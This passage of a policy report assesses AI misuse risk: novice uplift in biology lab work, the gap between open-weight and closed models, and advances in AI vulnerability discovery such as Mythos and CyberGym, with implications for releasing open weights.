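The studies measured different things. A language model can supply a missing fact or explain a calculation, which may be all that a computer task requires. A laboratory task also requires steady hands, good timing and the ability to notice problems. The model has little information about how the laboratory work is going unless the user describes it, and a beginner may not know what to describe.

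Small improvements are also hard to detect when people must complete several steps in a row. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 58% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.58⁵, or about 6.6%. If AI raises the chance for each step to 64%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.64⁵, or about 10.7%. In a group of 76 people, that means only about three more successes.

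The benefit also depends on users' skill with AI. In the computer study, the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers available. Training or better software could change this without any change to the model. A future trial might therefore find a larger benefit even from 2025 models, which people can keep using indefinitely if the weights are public.

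Together, the studies weaken the argument that high scores on written tests prove novices can carry out the work, but they do not show that laboratory skill will remain a barrier. The UN panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using biological agents, but it cites none. Its next point, that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood, fits the laboratory trial better.

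### New estimates of the capability gap

The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. This broadly supports the estimate in Bengio's November update, repeated in the February report, that the gap is less than a year. The range is more informative than a single figure because a government that prepares for the average delay may be too late for the abilities that open-weight models gain soonest.

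In October, one model appeared to nearly close the gap. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than that, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

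This ranking compares models by release date, although a company may have finished a closed model months before releasing it. A high overall score also does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is equally good at biology or hacking.

Moonshot's schedule left about eleven days between launching the model and the deadline for publishing its weights. The company could still have reconsidered during that time if someone had found a serious problem. This was a short version of the staged release that the February report describes, but it is very little time for outside researchers to test a model, let alone run a laboratory trial.

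The Singapore group's range gives a rough idea of when open-weight models might match particular closed ones. The dates below assume that the range also holds for dangerous abilities, which is uncertain:

| Closed-weight models | Date | Open-weight equivalent after 3 months | Open-weight equivalent after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, released with extra protections | May 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 |
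| Leading models at the time of the laboratory trial | June–August 2025 | September–November 2025 | June–August 2026 |
| Anthropic's Mythos, tested on software flaws | April 2026 | July 2026 | April 2027 |

On these assumptions, by August 2026 people could download models as capable as those in the laboratory trial. The trial's results are therefore more relevant to the open-weight models of 2026 than to the closed ones, which had become more capable than the models in the trial.

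### Hacking: strong results from closed models

Evidence on hacking changed more than evidence on biology. The UN panel describes April 2026 tests in which Anthropic's Mythos found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected through five million runs of automated testing tools.

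Advanced models helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, increase its security fixes from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

These results make the February report's account of AI's cybersecurity capabilities out of date. They do not overturn its finding that AI's effect on the number of real attacks was unknown, because defenders found these flaws and could start repairing them. The Singapore group reports a steep rise in misuse, including cyberattacks, but its executive summary gives no figures for it.

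In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk in this area to be low, assuming that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now needs to be re-examined. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. This was true in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot give defenders this advantage unless it shares the model with them before release.

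The advantage also depends on who receives the model. Large technology and financial companies took part in the defensive effort, while the panel notes that poorer countries often depend on foreign software and are less able to respond to attacks. An open-weight model could give their defenders an affordable tool, but attackers would get it too.

The UN panel's hacking scores all come from closed models, so they indicate what open-weight models may soon be able to do, not what they can do now. The Singapore group's research priorities include testing open-weight models that have been retrained for hacking.

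Some indirect evidence suggests that models less restricted than Mythos can find serious flaws. According to AI Forecast Ledger, OpenAI said in October that a security researcher had used its GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on the general index, so it may be able to find similar flaws. Only direct testing, including tests of a version retrained for hacking, could establish whether it can.
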